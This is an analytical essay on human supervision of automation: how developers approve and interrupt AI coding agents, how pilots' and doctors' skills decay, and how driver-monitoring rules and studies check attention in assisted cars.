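Software development provides records of supervision on a much larger scale. An AI coding agent uses a large language model to write code and take actions such as running commands or deleting files. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed how people supervised the company's own agent, Claude Code, which at the time asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

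Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets these changes as a shift in strategy from approving every step to watching the agent and intervening when necessary.

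The rise in interruptions is the main evidence for this interpretation, and it is ambiguous. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, which need more human input. If 10 percent of a beginner's turns and 30 percent of an expert's go wrong, a beginner who interrupts 5 percent of turns could be catching half of the problems, while an expert who interrupts 9 percent could be catching at most 30 percent. People who reach 750 sessions may also have supervised differently from the start.

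Users seem to interrupt agents mostly to get the task done. In Anthropic's data, they most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), then because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65 percent said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, but only 34 percent when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Risky commands may be rarer, but a high interruption rate is still weak evidence that users are watching for danger.

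However, approvals were already a poor safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like a vigilance decrement, although the testers who clicked through fastest may also have seen the most prompts.

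Anthropic used these results to promote an automated replacement for the prompts. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, so developers may catch more dangerous commands in their real work. But even at three times the measured rate, they would miss most of them.

The company also reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97 percent of the commands were safe, so the approval rate alone is not strong evidence of careless review. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent proposes, so they seem to pay attention when there is more to decide.

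Wu and colleagues found no sign that people who give their agents more autonomy report using more safeguards, as would be expected if experienced users were replacing approvals with other protection. Greater autonomy was associated with more frequent approval without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons, but had no significant link to safeguards in any of 110. People who reviewed code carefully were not reliably more careful about actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

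In a survey of developers, 70 percent of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers are self-reported, the sample doesn't represent all developers, and a one-time survey cannot show that anyone became less careful over time. Still, the results suggest that warning people about the risks will not be enough.

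Supervision also involves more than approving actions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, describes changing practices that begin during configuration and planning and continue through verification. A developer who confines the agent to a disposable copy of a project has less reason to study each command.

### Review of finished code

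Developers can also catch an agent's mistakes by reviewing its code before release, but evidence suggests that this review has become less thorough. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

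The company eventually reached its goal. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold over early 2025, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share with automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

If these shares apply to the same periods as the growth in volume, the number of pull requests without human review rose about ninefold, from 0.11 to 0.99 times the original volume. The number with a written human comment rose by about two thirds. Reviewers therefore did more detailed work in total, but there was much more code to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

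This looks more like a shortage of time than misplaced trust. In the checking model, a shortage of time raises *c*, so an organization may choose to check less even if it knows exactly how often the code is wrong. The reduced checking that *On Autopilot?* (2026) found in open-source projects is harder to defend. Most pull requests made with AI closed without explicit review, and those from contributors with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. For work done without AI, the pattern was the reverse.

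At the company, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Someone also has to notice a fault before reversing the change that caused it, so less checking could keep the number of reversals down.

Whether fewer approvals mean worse oversight depends on what the agent can do before somebody steps in. If the developer will test an edit and can easily undo it, watching and interrupting is probably better than clicking through prompts. But if a command deletes a customer database, an interruption comes too late. Giving up approval then removes the last human check, even if it was a weak one, so the developer needs to have restricted the agent's access beforehand. Anthropic argues that requiring people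 to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It has a commercial interest in fewer prompts, but the experiments on monitoring support its argument.

None of these studies measured what share of harmful actions experienced users stop in time during their own work. A company could measure this by occasionally planting a harmless imitation of a dangerous action, much as airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray scans that security screeners inspect. If users know that some failures are planted and are held accountable for missing them, the planted failures also raise the λ they respond to, which gives them a reason to keep checking after real failures become rare.

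## Loss of manual skill and ways to maintain it

An operator who notices a failure still has to correct it, perhaps by hand for the first time in months. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that people who mostly monitor would lose the skills they need for this. Later experiments with pilots suggest that some of these skills fade much faster than others.

Suppose an airplane's altimeter starts to lag during a climb. A pilot who has kept only hand-control skill can hold the altitude it shows, but the airplane will be at the wrong altitude. Instrument scanning, the habit of looking from one instrument to the next, lets the pilot notice that a second altimeter disagrees. The pilot then has to decide which altimeter is wrong, work out how high the airplane really is, and keep track of what the flight plan requires next.

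### How quickly skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined studies in which people learned a task, stopped doing it, and took a test later. Its main analysis covers 178 results from 8,719 participants. Performance fell by an average of 0.75 standard deviations on physical tasks, which depend on strength and coordination, and by 1.15 on cognitive tasks, which depend on perception, problem solving and decisions. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after the break would do worse than 77 percent of freshly trained people on a physical task and 87 percent on a cognitive one.

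An airline can't use these averages to decide how often its pilots should practice. The average loss was 1.01 standard deviations after a break of one to seven days, but only 0.65 after one to three months. Longer breaks don't restore skill, so the difference must come mostly from the tasks and people in each group of studies. Only three results covered breaks of more than a year, and 88 percent of the data came from laboratories.

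A newer meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 457 reports on skills that involve movement and estimates a monthly rate of loss. Without practice, people lost half of the accuracy they had gained from training after about 6.5 months, but took about 13 months to lose half of the speed they had gained. If the same is true of driving, takeover time is a poor test of skill loss, because a driver who turns the wheel as promptly as a year ago may turn it less accurately.

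Researchers disagree about how well people retain fixed sequences of actions, such as the procedure for a runaway stabilizer. Arthur and colleagues were surprised to find that people retained them better than continuous tasks like tracking a target. Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found the opposite.

All of this research concerns people who completely stopped doing a task. A pilot who uses an autopilot still lands the airplane and is supposed to follow what the automation is doing, which might preserve some skills.

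### Airline pilots without their automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator to find out which skills pilots retain. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours, mostly in highly automated airplanes. Only two even sometimes practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) turned off.

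The pilots' hand control and scanning had held up fairly well. With both aids off during the arrival, they strayed from course on 1 of 48 assignments and missed the assigned altitude by more than 300 feet on 5 of 48. With everything switched on, they made no course errors and one altitude error. The researchers found no significant link between these errors and how recently the pilots had practiced.

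The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, using radio beacons and paper charts. All of them had trained to do this, but none had practiced it recently.

| Navigation task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
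| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

The pilots still knew how to operate the radio equipment. They made mistakes when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next, tasks the computer normally does for them. Only one pilot made none of the errors the researchers counted.

The researchers also secretly disabled the alerts that would normally report a faulty altimeter, then made one altimeter lag. Every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but 5 of the 16 did not check the other altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty one more than 300 feet away from their assigned altitude.

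Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation skills by following along while the computer navigates, and lose them if they think about something else. This is plausible, but the correlation could also arise if easily distracted people navigate badly without having lost any skill.

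Other research has found a greater decline in hand-flying skill. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, the simulated autopilot failed before landing and pilots had to follow the runway's guidance beams by hand. Licensing standards allow a deviation of one dot on the cockpit display. Seven of 27 long-haul captains exceeded it, compared with 2 of 30 short-haul first officers, and the captains' average error was more than twice as large. The captains had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, and the first officers 16.6. But the captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier airplane. The first officers had also recently practiced flying by hand in simulator training, while the captains' sessions had emphasized decision-making.

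Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, separated some of these factors by testing 126 randomly selected pilots, grouped by rank (captain or first officer) and fleet (long-haul or short-haul). Fleet type predicted performance best, and long-haul pilots flew worse. Recent practice mattered more than total experience or time since flight school. This is good evidence that age and rank do not explain the whole difference, although long-haul pilots also usually fly larger airplanes.

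The studies conflict less than they seem to. Casner and colleagues counted a pilot as off the approach course only when the indicator reached the end of its scale, well beyond one dot, so a pilot could exceed the licensing limit and still count as on course. Hand control seems to get less precise without practice but remains usable, while navigation and diagnosis can fail completely.

Pilots may not realize how much manual flying skill they have lost. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) reports that 30 airline pilots flew basic instrument maneuvers below the standard for a US airline license. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, pilots in Gillen's earlier work rated their skills higher than their flying justified, so an airline cannot rely on asking pilots whether they need practice.

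### What Air France 447 can prove

Haslbeck and colleagues cite the 2009 crash of Air France 447 as a prominent sign of poor manual flying skills. Ice crystals blocked the Airbus A330's airspeed probes at cruising altitude, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying raised the nose and mostly kept it raised. The airplane climbed and stalled, and a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The airplane fell into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

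The flight recorder data show that this crew failed to control a flyable airplane. This refutes the assumption that every trained airline crew will recover, but it doesn't show that these pilots had lost a skill. Investigators would also need evidence that the pilots could once have handled the same situation. The BEA found that neither copilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. They may never have had the skill, in which case an airline would need to add it to the training program rather than schedule more frequent refreshers.

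The accident also does not separate the effect of manual skill from the effects of other problems in the cockpit. The pilots were surprised, their instruments disagreed, and the stall warning stopped when the measured airspeed became too low for the system to accept. When the pilot lowered the nose, the warning came back, which could have made the right action seem wrong. The accident cannot provide a failure rate either, since investigators study it because the crew failed. More than a dozen crews of similar airplanes had lost their airspeed readings and kept control.

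In a simulator experiment, Casner and colleagues blocked the airspeed system so that every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong. All but one of the 16 pilots followed the readings until the stick shaker warned of a stall. Half of the pilots set off the warning no more than twice, and the other half set it off 4 to 13 times. Fourteen correctly lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five also added thrust.

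The test was harsher than most real flights because the copilot had instructions not to suggest solutions. It also had no comparison group of pilots who regularly flew by hand, so it shows a weakness but does not prove its cause.

### Colonoscopy after exposure to AI

The most discussed recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, doctors pass a camera through the colon to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors at four Polish centers performed without such a tool after they had begun using one.

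The centers introduced the AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

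Because this was a before-and-after comparison, something else may have changed at the same time. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences. The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation for the decline. The review found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling in clinicians.

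Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. In the later period they did almost half of their examinations without AI, and three months of partial use seems too short to erode skills built up over an average of 27 years. They may instead have started waiting for the AI's markings. A letter about the study cites separate research in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI helped them. If that habit carried over to examinations without AI, it could lower detection immediately.

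In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the result as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practice a task less once a tool does it reliably and focus more on other tasks. They propose scheduled work with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. The audits are a good idea. However, the Polish doctors already worked with the AI off on many days, so if the decline is real, such days are not enough by themselves, and doctors might also need to learn what they had missed.

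Budzyń and colleagues replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses and that clinical trials should now test whether the effect is real. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, however, describes signs that doctors learn from using AI. For a safety argument, the Polish result is a reason to measure how well people work without the automation, but it is too uncertain to use as a rate of skill decay.

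### What regulators ask pilots to practice

Aviation regulators already assume that some skills fade without practice. US and European rules generally require an airline pilot to have made three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days, in the airplane or a suitable simulator. The long-haul captains Haslbeck and colleagues tested made about ten landings in 90 days, if their recent month was typical, and a quarter of them still broke the licensing limit. Counting landings also doesn't measure skill in navigation or diagnosis.

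US airlines must have their pilots use simulators to practice recovering from stalls and flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings, in slow flight, and during instrument departures and arrivals. The FAA's 2022 guidance on managing the flight path also recommends that airlines give pilots opportunities to fly by hand in normal service when conditions are suitable. EASA gave similar advice in a 2013 safety bulletin.

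Casner and colleagues conclude that flying by hand while following the flight director probably does not maintain a pilot's instrument-scanning skill, because the display shows the pilot what to do. They recommend practicing without it, along with either frequent exercises in navigation and diagnosis or more active monitoring of the computer. They doubt that people can stay attentive to a system that seldom fails, so the exercises are the safer choice.

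Regulators base practice intervals partly on research on forgetting and partly on convention. Casner and colleagues trace some US rules to studies from the 1970s, which found that thinking skills deteriorate faster than manual control. As of 2014, US rules let a pilot fly alone by visual reference after almost two years without flying, but allowed instrument flight only after a gap of six months or less. EASA lets airlines use evidence-based training, which uses data from accidents, incidents and training to help determine how often to cover each topic.

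Practicing at regular intervals is useful only if the practice transfers to real failures. In Casner and colleagues' experiment, pilots who said they sometimes practiced with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others, perhaps because their airlines kept repeating a few familiar failures. Landman and colleagues' small trial of unpredictable and varied exercises had a better result. Varying the failure and its timing costs little in a simulator an airline already uses, so the evidence is strong enough to justify doing it.

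### Returning a task to the operator

Operators can also practice during their work. In adaptive allocation, the system returns an automated task to the operator for a time and then takes it back.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether briefly returning a task to manual control helps people detect automation failures. Participants completed three 30-minute sessions in a flight simulation like the one in Parasuraman's 1993 complacency experiments. Automation monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. In the first 40 minutes, all groups were poor at detecting the automation's failures. One group then monitored the engines by hand for 10 minutes. In a second group, only people who had performed below a set standard did so. The control groups never took the task back. After the automation took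 over again, the first two groups detected significantly more of its failures in the remaining time.

Ten minutes of manual control is too short to rebuild a skill lost over months. The manual period probably renewed people's attention or reminded them what a fault looked like, so the experiment supports adaptive allocation as a remedy for complacency more than for skill decay. The experiment continued for only 40 minutes after the manual period, and a system might have to return the task to the operator on every flight or drive to keep the benefit.

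Switching back and forth between manual and automated control could itself impair performance. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), people did a task by hand for 10 minutes, watched automation do it for 10, then resumed control, and repeated this cycle four times. The researchers found no lasting loss of performance when people took the task back. But each group had only six people, too few to rule out a modest loss, and the switches followed a regular pattern.

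A car that returned steering to the driver every hour would require a takeover each time, and some drivers would be looking at a phone or confused about which mode the car was in. The car should therefore return control only on an easy stretch of road, and keep steering until the driver has clearly taken over.

### Competence as a maintained condition

A safety argument often states that "trained operators can take over", as if training were permanent. Engineers could instead state competence as a condition that somebody has to maintain:

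| Part of the claim | Example for an airline |
|---|---|
| Required level | At least 95 percent of pilots can avoid a stall when all airspeed readings are wrong |
| Decay estimate | Performance falls by 0.08 standard deviations a month without practice |
| Practice interval | Six months |
| Test | Each pilot's first attempt in the simulator, without a briefing and before any practice |

The decay estimate in this example is the average rate for accuracy in *Procedural skill retention and decay*. To connect this rate to the interval, suppose that pilots' scores follow a bell curve whose average, right after practice, is 2.2 standard deviations above the required level. After *t* months, the average is 2.2 − 0.08*t* standard deviations above that level.

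| Months since practice | Average margin, in standard deviations | Pilots below the required level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 1.4% |
| 6 | 1.72 | 4.3% |
| 12 | 1.24 | 11% |

For 95 percent of pilots to remain above the required level, the margin must be at least 1.645. The longest acceptable interval is therefore

(2.2 − 1.645) / 0.08 = 6.9 months.

If skill at diagnosing the fault decays twice as fast, the limit falls to 3.5 months and the six-month interval is too long. The airline can therefore start with a decay rate averaged over many different tasks, but it has to replace that rate with its own results. Skill also can't keep declining in a straight line indefinitely, because people cannot lose more than training gave them.

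The test has to come first in the session because people relearn quickly. If pilots warm up first, the airline measures how well they perform after practice rather than how well they would have performed on a flight the day before. Some US airlines already collect these "first look" results under an FAA training program and use them to detect skills that have faded between sessions.

Airlines can gather this evidence much faster than carmakers. A perfect result from 59 randomly chosen pilots would support the 95 percent claim, and an airline with 2,000 pilots would collect 4,000 first attempts a year. If too many pilots fail, the airline can shorten the interval between sessions, and the manufacturer may have to change the design so that it depends less on the crew. A pilot who misses a session should not fly until they have caught up, because the safety argument depends on that practice.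 Pilots will expect something to go wrong in a simulator, so even their first attempts probably go somewhat better than they would in flight.

### Practice with passengers on board

Practicing on real flights is cheap and uses the real airplane, but it exposes passengers to a pilot's mistakes. Suppose that a pilot faces a dangerous loss of automation once in 1,000 years of flying, and that regular practice lowers the chance of a fatal response from 5 to 2 percent. The benefit per pilot per year is

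0.001 × (0.05 − 0.02) = 0.00003.

If the pilot flies 30 practice approaches a year, the practice saves lives only if each approach adds a risk of less than 0.00003 / 30, or one in a million. This limit is several times the recent average risk of a fatal crash on an entire airline flight. Hand-flying an approach in calm weather with an alert colleague watching could plausibly stay below it, but hand-flying one at night in a storm might not. Making the automation ten times more reliable would make the limit ten times stricter, because the pilot would need the skill less often.

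These inputs are invented, but they illustrate why airlines should have pilots practice common skills on passenger flights and dangerous failures, such as a blocked airspeed probe, in a simulator.

Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that some pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear triggering alerts in the airline's flight data monitoring. Most survey participants considered practice in normal service important, and the report concludes that simulator training alone is insufficient. To encourage practice, airlines could stop punishing small deviations made during it, while still using the data to decide who needs more training.

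### Why private drivers have no equivalent

Most drivers pass a road test once and never take another. According to a 1991 driving study quoted by Haslbeck and colleagues, adequate skills "cannot be assumed" in experienced motorists just because they once mastered them. Yet no employer schedules training for private drivers, and a license usually covers any ordinary car, regardless of its automation.

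A training and testing regime for drivers like the one airlines use for pilots would be enormous. The United States has more than 230 million licensed drivers. If each spent one hour a year in a simulator, and each simulator ran for 2,000 hours a year, the country would need about 115,000 simulators. Governments would also have to take licenses away from people who failed, many of whom need to drive to work.

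Current drivers may not need that much training. They still steer by hand on most trips, and in the field test that Cicchino cited, people used Volvo's Pilot Assist on at most a fifth of their highway miles. Skill loss will become a greater concern if automation takes over most driving, and especially if people learn to drive with it. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result on hand control applies only to people who first learned the skill well.

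A carmaker could build part of a manual practice regime into the car, for example by making Level 3 driving unavailable to anyone who has not driven by hand in the past month. This would maintain ordinary steering and braking skills, but if drivers resemble pilots, those skills would last fairly well without it. An uneventful manual drive also gives no practice in recognizing that the automation has failed.

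## Driver monitoring as a runtime check on the fallback assumption

An airline can test its pilots' manual flying every six months. A carmaker cannot test its customers this way, but its cars can monitor them on every trip with a camera or a steering wheel sensor. This is a form of runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks during operation whether an assumption behind the safety argument still holds and triggers a safe response if it does not.

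### How runtime assurance works

Suppose a neural network that is too complicated to verify is flying a drone. Engineers add a monitor that keeps checking whether the drone can still turn round before it leaves its permitted area. If the drone is about to lose that option, the monitor gives control to a simple autopilot, which turns the drone back. The engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the simple autopilot, because these keep the drone inside the area whatever the neural network does.

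The monitor has to measure what the assumption is about, in this case whether the drone can still turn back. It also has to act early enough that detecting the problem and responding to it take less than the time budget. Finally, the response has to work when the assumption is false. The simple autopilot does because it doesn't need the neural network.

In a Level 2 car, the assumption is that the driver is watching the road and ready to act. A typical system checks this in five steps:

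1. A steering-wheel sensor detects the driver's hands, or a camera records the driver's eyes and head.
2. Software estimates from these signals whether the driver is attentive. For drowsiness, it may use how long the eyelids stay closed.
3. If the driver seems inattentive for too long, the car shows a warning.
4. If the driver doesn't respond, the car adds a sound or vibration and then tells the driver to take control.
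5. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car slows to a stop. It may also lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip.

The warnings rely on a response from the same driver whose attention is in doubt, so when the fallback assumption is false, only the automatic stop works, because it does not need the driver.

A Level 3 car needs a different check because its user may look away from the road. The monitor has to establish whether the user is awake, in the driver's seat and able to respond to a takeover request.

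### Warning times in UN and EU rules

UN Regulation 171 covers "driver control assistance systems", which are roughly Level 2 systems. It matters in Europe and Japan but does not apply in the United States. Under the original 2024 text, published by EUR-Lex, the assistance can work only if the driver wears a seat belt and the car can monitor the driver's engagement. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away. Above 10 km/h, the car has to respond within set times. The table adds up the longest delays allowed and compares them with the older Regulation 79, as described in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024), a briefing for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group.

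| Latest time for | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel | Hands off the wheel, Regulation 79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 5 s | 5 s* | 15 s |
| Stronger warning | 8 s | 15 s* | 30 s |
| Instruction to take control | 13 s | No separate limit | None |
| Automatic response | 18 s | 25 s* | 60 s |

*Up to 5 seconds later if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road.

The automatic response has also changed. Under the older rules, the system switched itself off, which could leave nobody steering if the driver was asleep. Regulation 171 instead requires the car to bring itself to a safe stop. If this happens more than once, the system must stay unavailable until the car is restarted.

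These limits restrict how long a driver can be inattentive, but they do not ensure that the driver is attentive when a failure occurs. In the lane-keeping example, the car crossed the edge of its lane 3 seconds after the controller lost the markings. Suppose the driver needs 1 second to steer after looking up, and the failure comes at a random moment during a 5-second glance at a phone. The driver must look up within 2 seconds of the failure, and there is a 3 in 5 chance that they won't. If every glance lasted 2 seconds or less, the driver would always be in time.

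Mütze argues for a 2-second limit, citing a 2006 study of everyday driving in which looking away from the road for more than 2 seconds was associated with at least twice the risk of a crash or near-crash. That study predates lane centering, so the risk may differ while automation is steering correctly. But a safety argument relies on the driver when the automation isn't working, and in those moments a long glance is probably at least as dangerous as it was in 2006.

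The EU's separate rules on distraction warnings apply whether or not the automation is on. According to Mütze, the car must warn the driver after 3.5 seconds of distraction at speeds above 50 km/h, with another 1.5 seconds allowed in exceptional situations. Between 20 and 49 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds, even though these speeds are typical on streets with cyclists and children. The minimum requirements also cover only looks toward the lap or feet, so a car can comply without detecting a driver who is looking at a phone mounted on the dashboard.

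A time limit on single glances also misses drivers who look away briefly but often. Under a 5-second limit, the Uber operator in Tempe could have received her first warning only about 1 second before the impact. A monitor that added up her earlier glances at her phone could have warned her much sooner. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances but leaves the method to them. In its driver monitoring tests, Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, has counted a driver as distracted after a single 3-second look away, or after shorter looks that add up to 10 seconds within 30. Its 2026 rating scheme gives driver monitoring more weight.

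### Changes to the UN rules in 2026

A second revision of Regulation 171 adds stronger requirements for monitoring drivers but also lets cars do more. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), cars may start maneuvers such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it on other roads, including city streets. *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, reports that a UN committee adopted the revision in June.

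China's representative had asked in January whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's had raised a similar question. According to the session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the chair of the drafting group answered that each revision added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. That doesn't answer the question. A driver whose car overtakes by itself has less to do than one who has to approve each maneuver, so evidence from earlier systems, even if it existed, might not apply to the new ones. The revision does require manufacturers to report safety-critical events to the authorities, and those reports could eventually provide some of this evidence.

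Drowsiness is also getting more attention. GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026) reports that countries voted 35 to 0 for a new UN regulation on drowsiness warnings, modeled on a 2021 EU rule.

### Safeguard ratings and the Tesla recall

The United States has no equivalent of Regulation 171, so ratings and recalls have more influence there. In March 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems. The criteria included whether each system monitored the driver's eyes and hands, how its warnings escalated, and whether it worked with the seat belt unfastened. Eleven systems were rated poor, two marginal, and one, from Lexus, acceptable, while none earned the top rating of good. Because the ratings assess safeguard design, they show which systems would detect an inattentive driver but not how often those drivers crash.

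Tesla's recall of December 2023 was the largest attempt to improve a driver monitor after release. It covered about 2 million cars, nearly all that the company had sold in the United States. The US regulator, NHTSA, had concluded that Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. Tesla's software update made warnings more prominent and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to stay attentive.

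In April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. It then opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate. Updated cars had continued to crash, and part of the remedy required owners to opt in and was easy for drivers to reverse.

To judge whether the update worked, NHTSA would need to compare crash rates per mile with Autopilot on, before and after the update, and allow for changes in where people used it. A few crashes afterward don't show that the update failed, since even a good monitor would not prevent every crash. The optional settings are a clearer weakness. If a safety argument relies on a monitor to detect inattentive drivers, those drivers should not be able to choose a weaker version of it.

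### Drivers who watch and still crash

Even a perfect eye tracker can establish only where a driver is looking. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether that information is enough. In two of their test-track experiments, 76 people supervised an apparently automated Volvo for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. All had been told that the automation could fail to respond to objects in the lane, and they received reminders if they looked away too much. At the end, the vehicle ahead suddenly changed lanes, revealing a stationary balloon car or a garbage bag about 3 seconds away, and the Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

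The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and, where the system required it, their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed while looking at the object.

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the same 76 drives in more detail. The object came into view 11 seconds before the car would reach it, then disappeared behind the vehicle ahead. Of the 21 drivers who crashed, none braked, about half never steered, and a third had their hands off the wheel at impact. Requiring hands on the wheel did not reduce crashes, as 9 of 30 drivers crashed with the requirement and 12 of 46 without it.

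The drivers' expectations of the automation seem to have mattered more. Afterwards, each driver rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle the situation:

| Reported trust | Drivers | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| High | 46 | 21 |
| Medium | 4 | 0 |
| Low | 26 | 0 |

Almost all the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, despite what they had been told. Some of this may be hindsight, because drivers who have just hit a balloon car have a reason to say they were relying on the automation. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the result as an association. But drivers with high trust steered later, at a median of 1.1 seconds before reaching the object compared with 1.9 seconds for those with low trust, which is consistent with them waiting for the car to react.

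Training may not be the solution, since 60 of these drivers had received detailed classroom instruction. In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) gave some of their 96 drivers training that deliberately overstated or understated what the car could do. Those trained to expect more took their hands off the wheel more often on public roads, but training did not affect how quickly drivers responded when the car left its lane or a slow vehicle suddenly appeared ahead. Several drivers did not brake for the slow vehicle and left the braking to the adaptive cruise control. After a surprise event, drivers spent more time watching the road and holding the wheel.

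Monitoring is still useful. A driver looking at a phone cannot respond to a garbage bag at all, and attention over a longer period may reveal more than attention in the last few seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis of glances during the 30 minutes before the conflict, in which 70 percent of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead. Crashing was also associated with an unusually fixed gaze and slow responses to reminders. A car could use these patterns to identify drivers who need more than another reminder, as long as not too many safe drivers show them too.

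Holding the wheel may also help with some failures. Pipkorn and colleagues note earlier research in which drivers handled lane drift better when the system made them hold the wheel after they ignored visual warnings. This is plausible because drivers can feel the car steering the wrong way through the wheel, but they get no such cue about an object ahead. A manufacturer that relies on a hands-on requirement should therefore specify which failures it is meant to cover.

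### How drivers adapt to reminders

Drivers also learn how the monitor works. The 14 new Autopilot users in *Finding windows of opportunity* drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on over a month. Their cars judged attention only from the force on the steering wheel. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every 3 miles. Only 72 escalated beyond the first reminder, and 16 ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

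Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of escalated warnings per mile fell by 64 percent, while the rate of first reminders rose by 26 percent. Drivers answered reminders faster and had fewer lockouts over time. In the moments around a reminder, they also spent more time looking away from the road, doing other things, and driving with both hands off the wheel. The month-long study of Volvo drivers found a similar rise in disengagement in two of its three groups.

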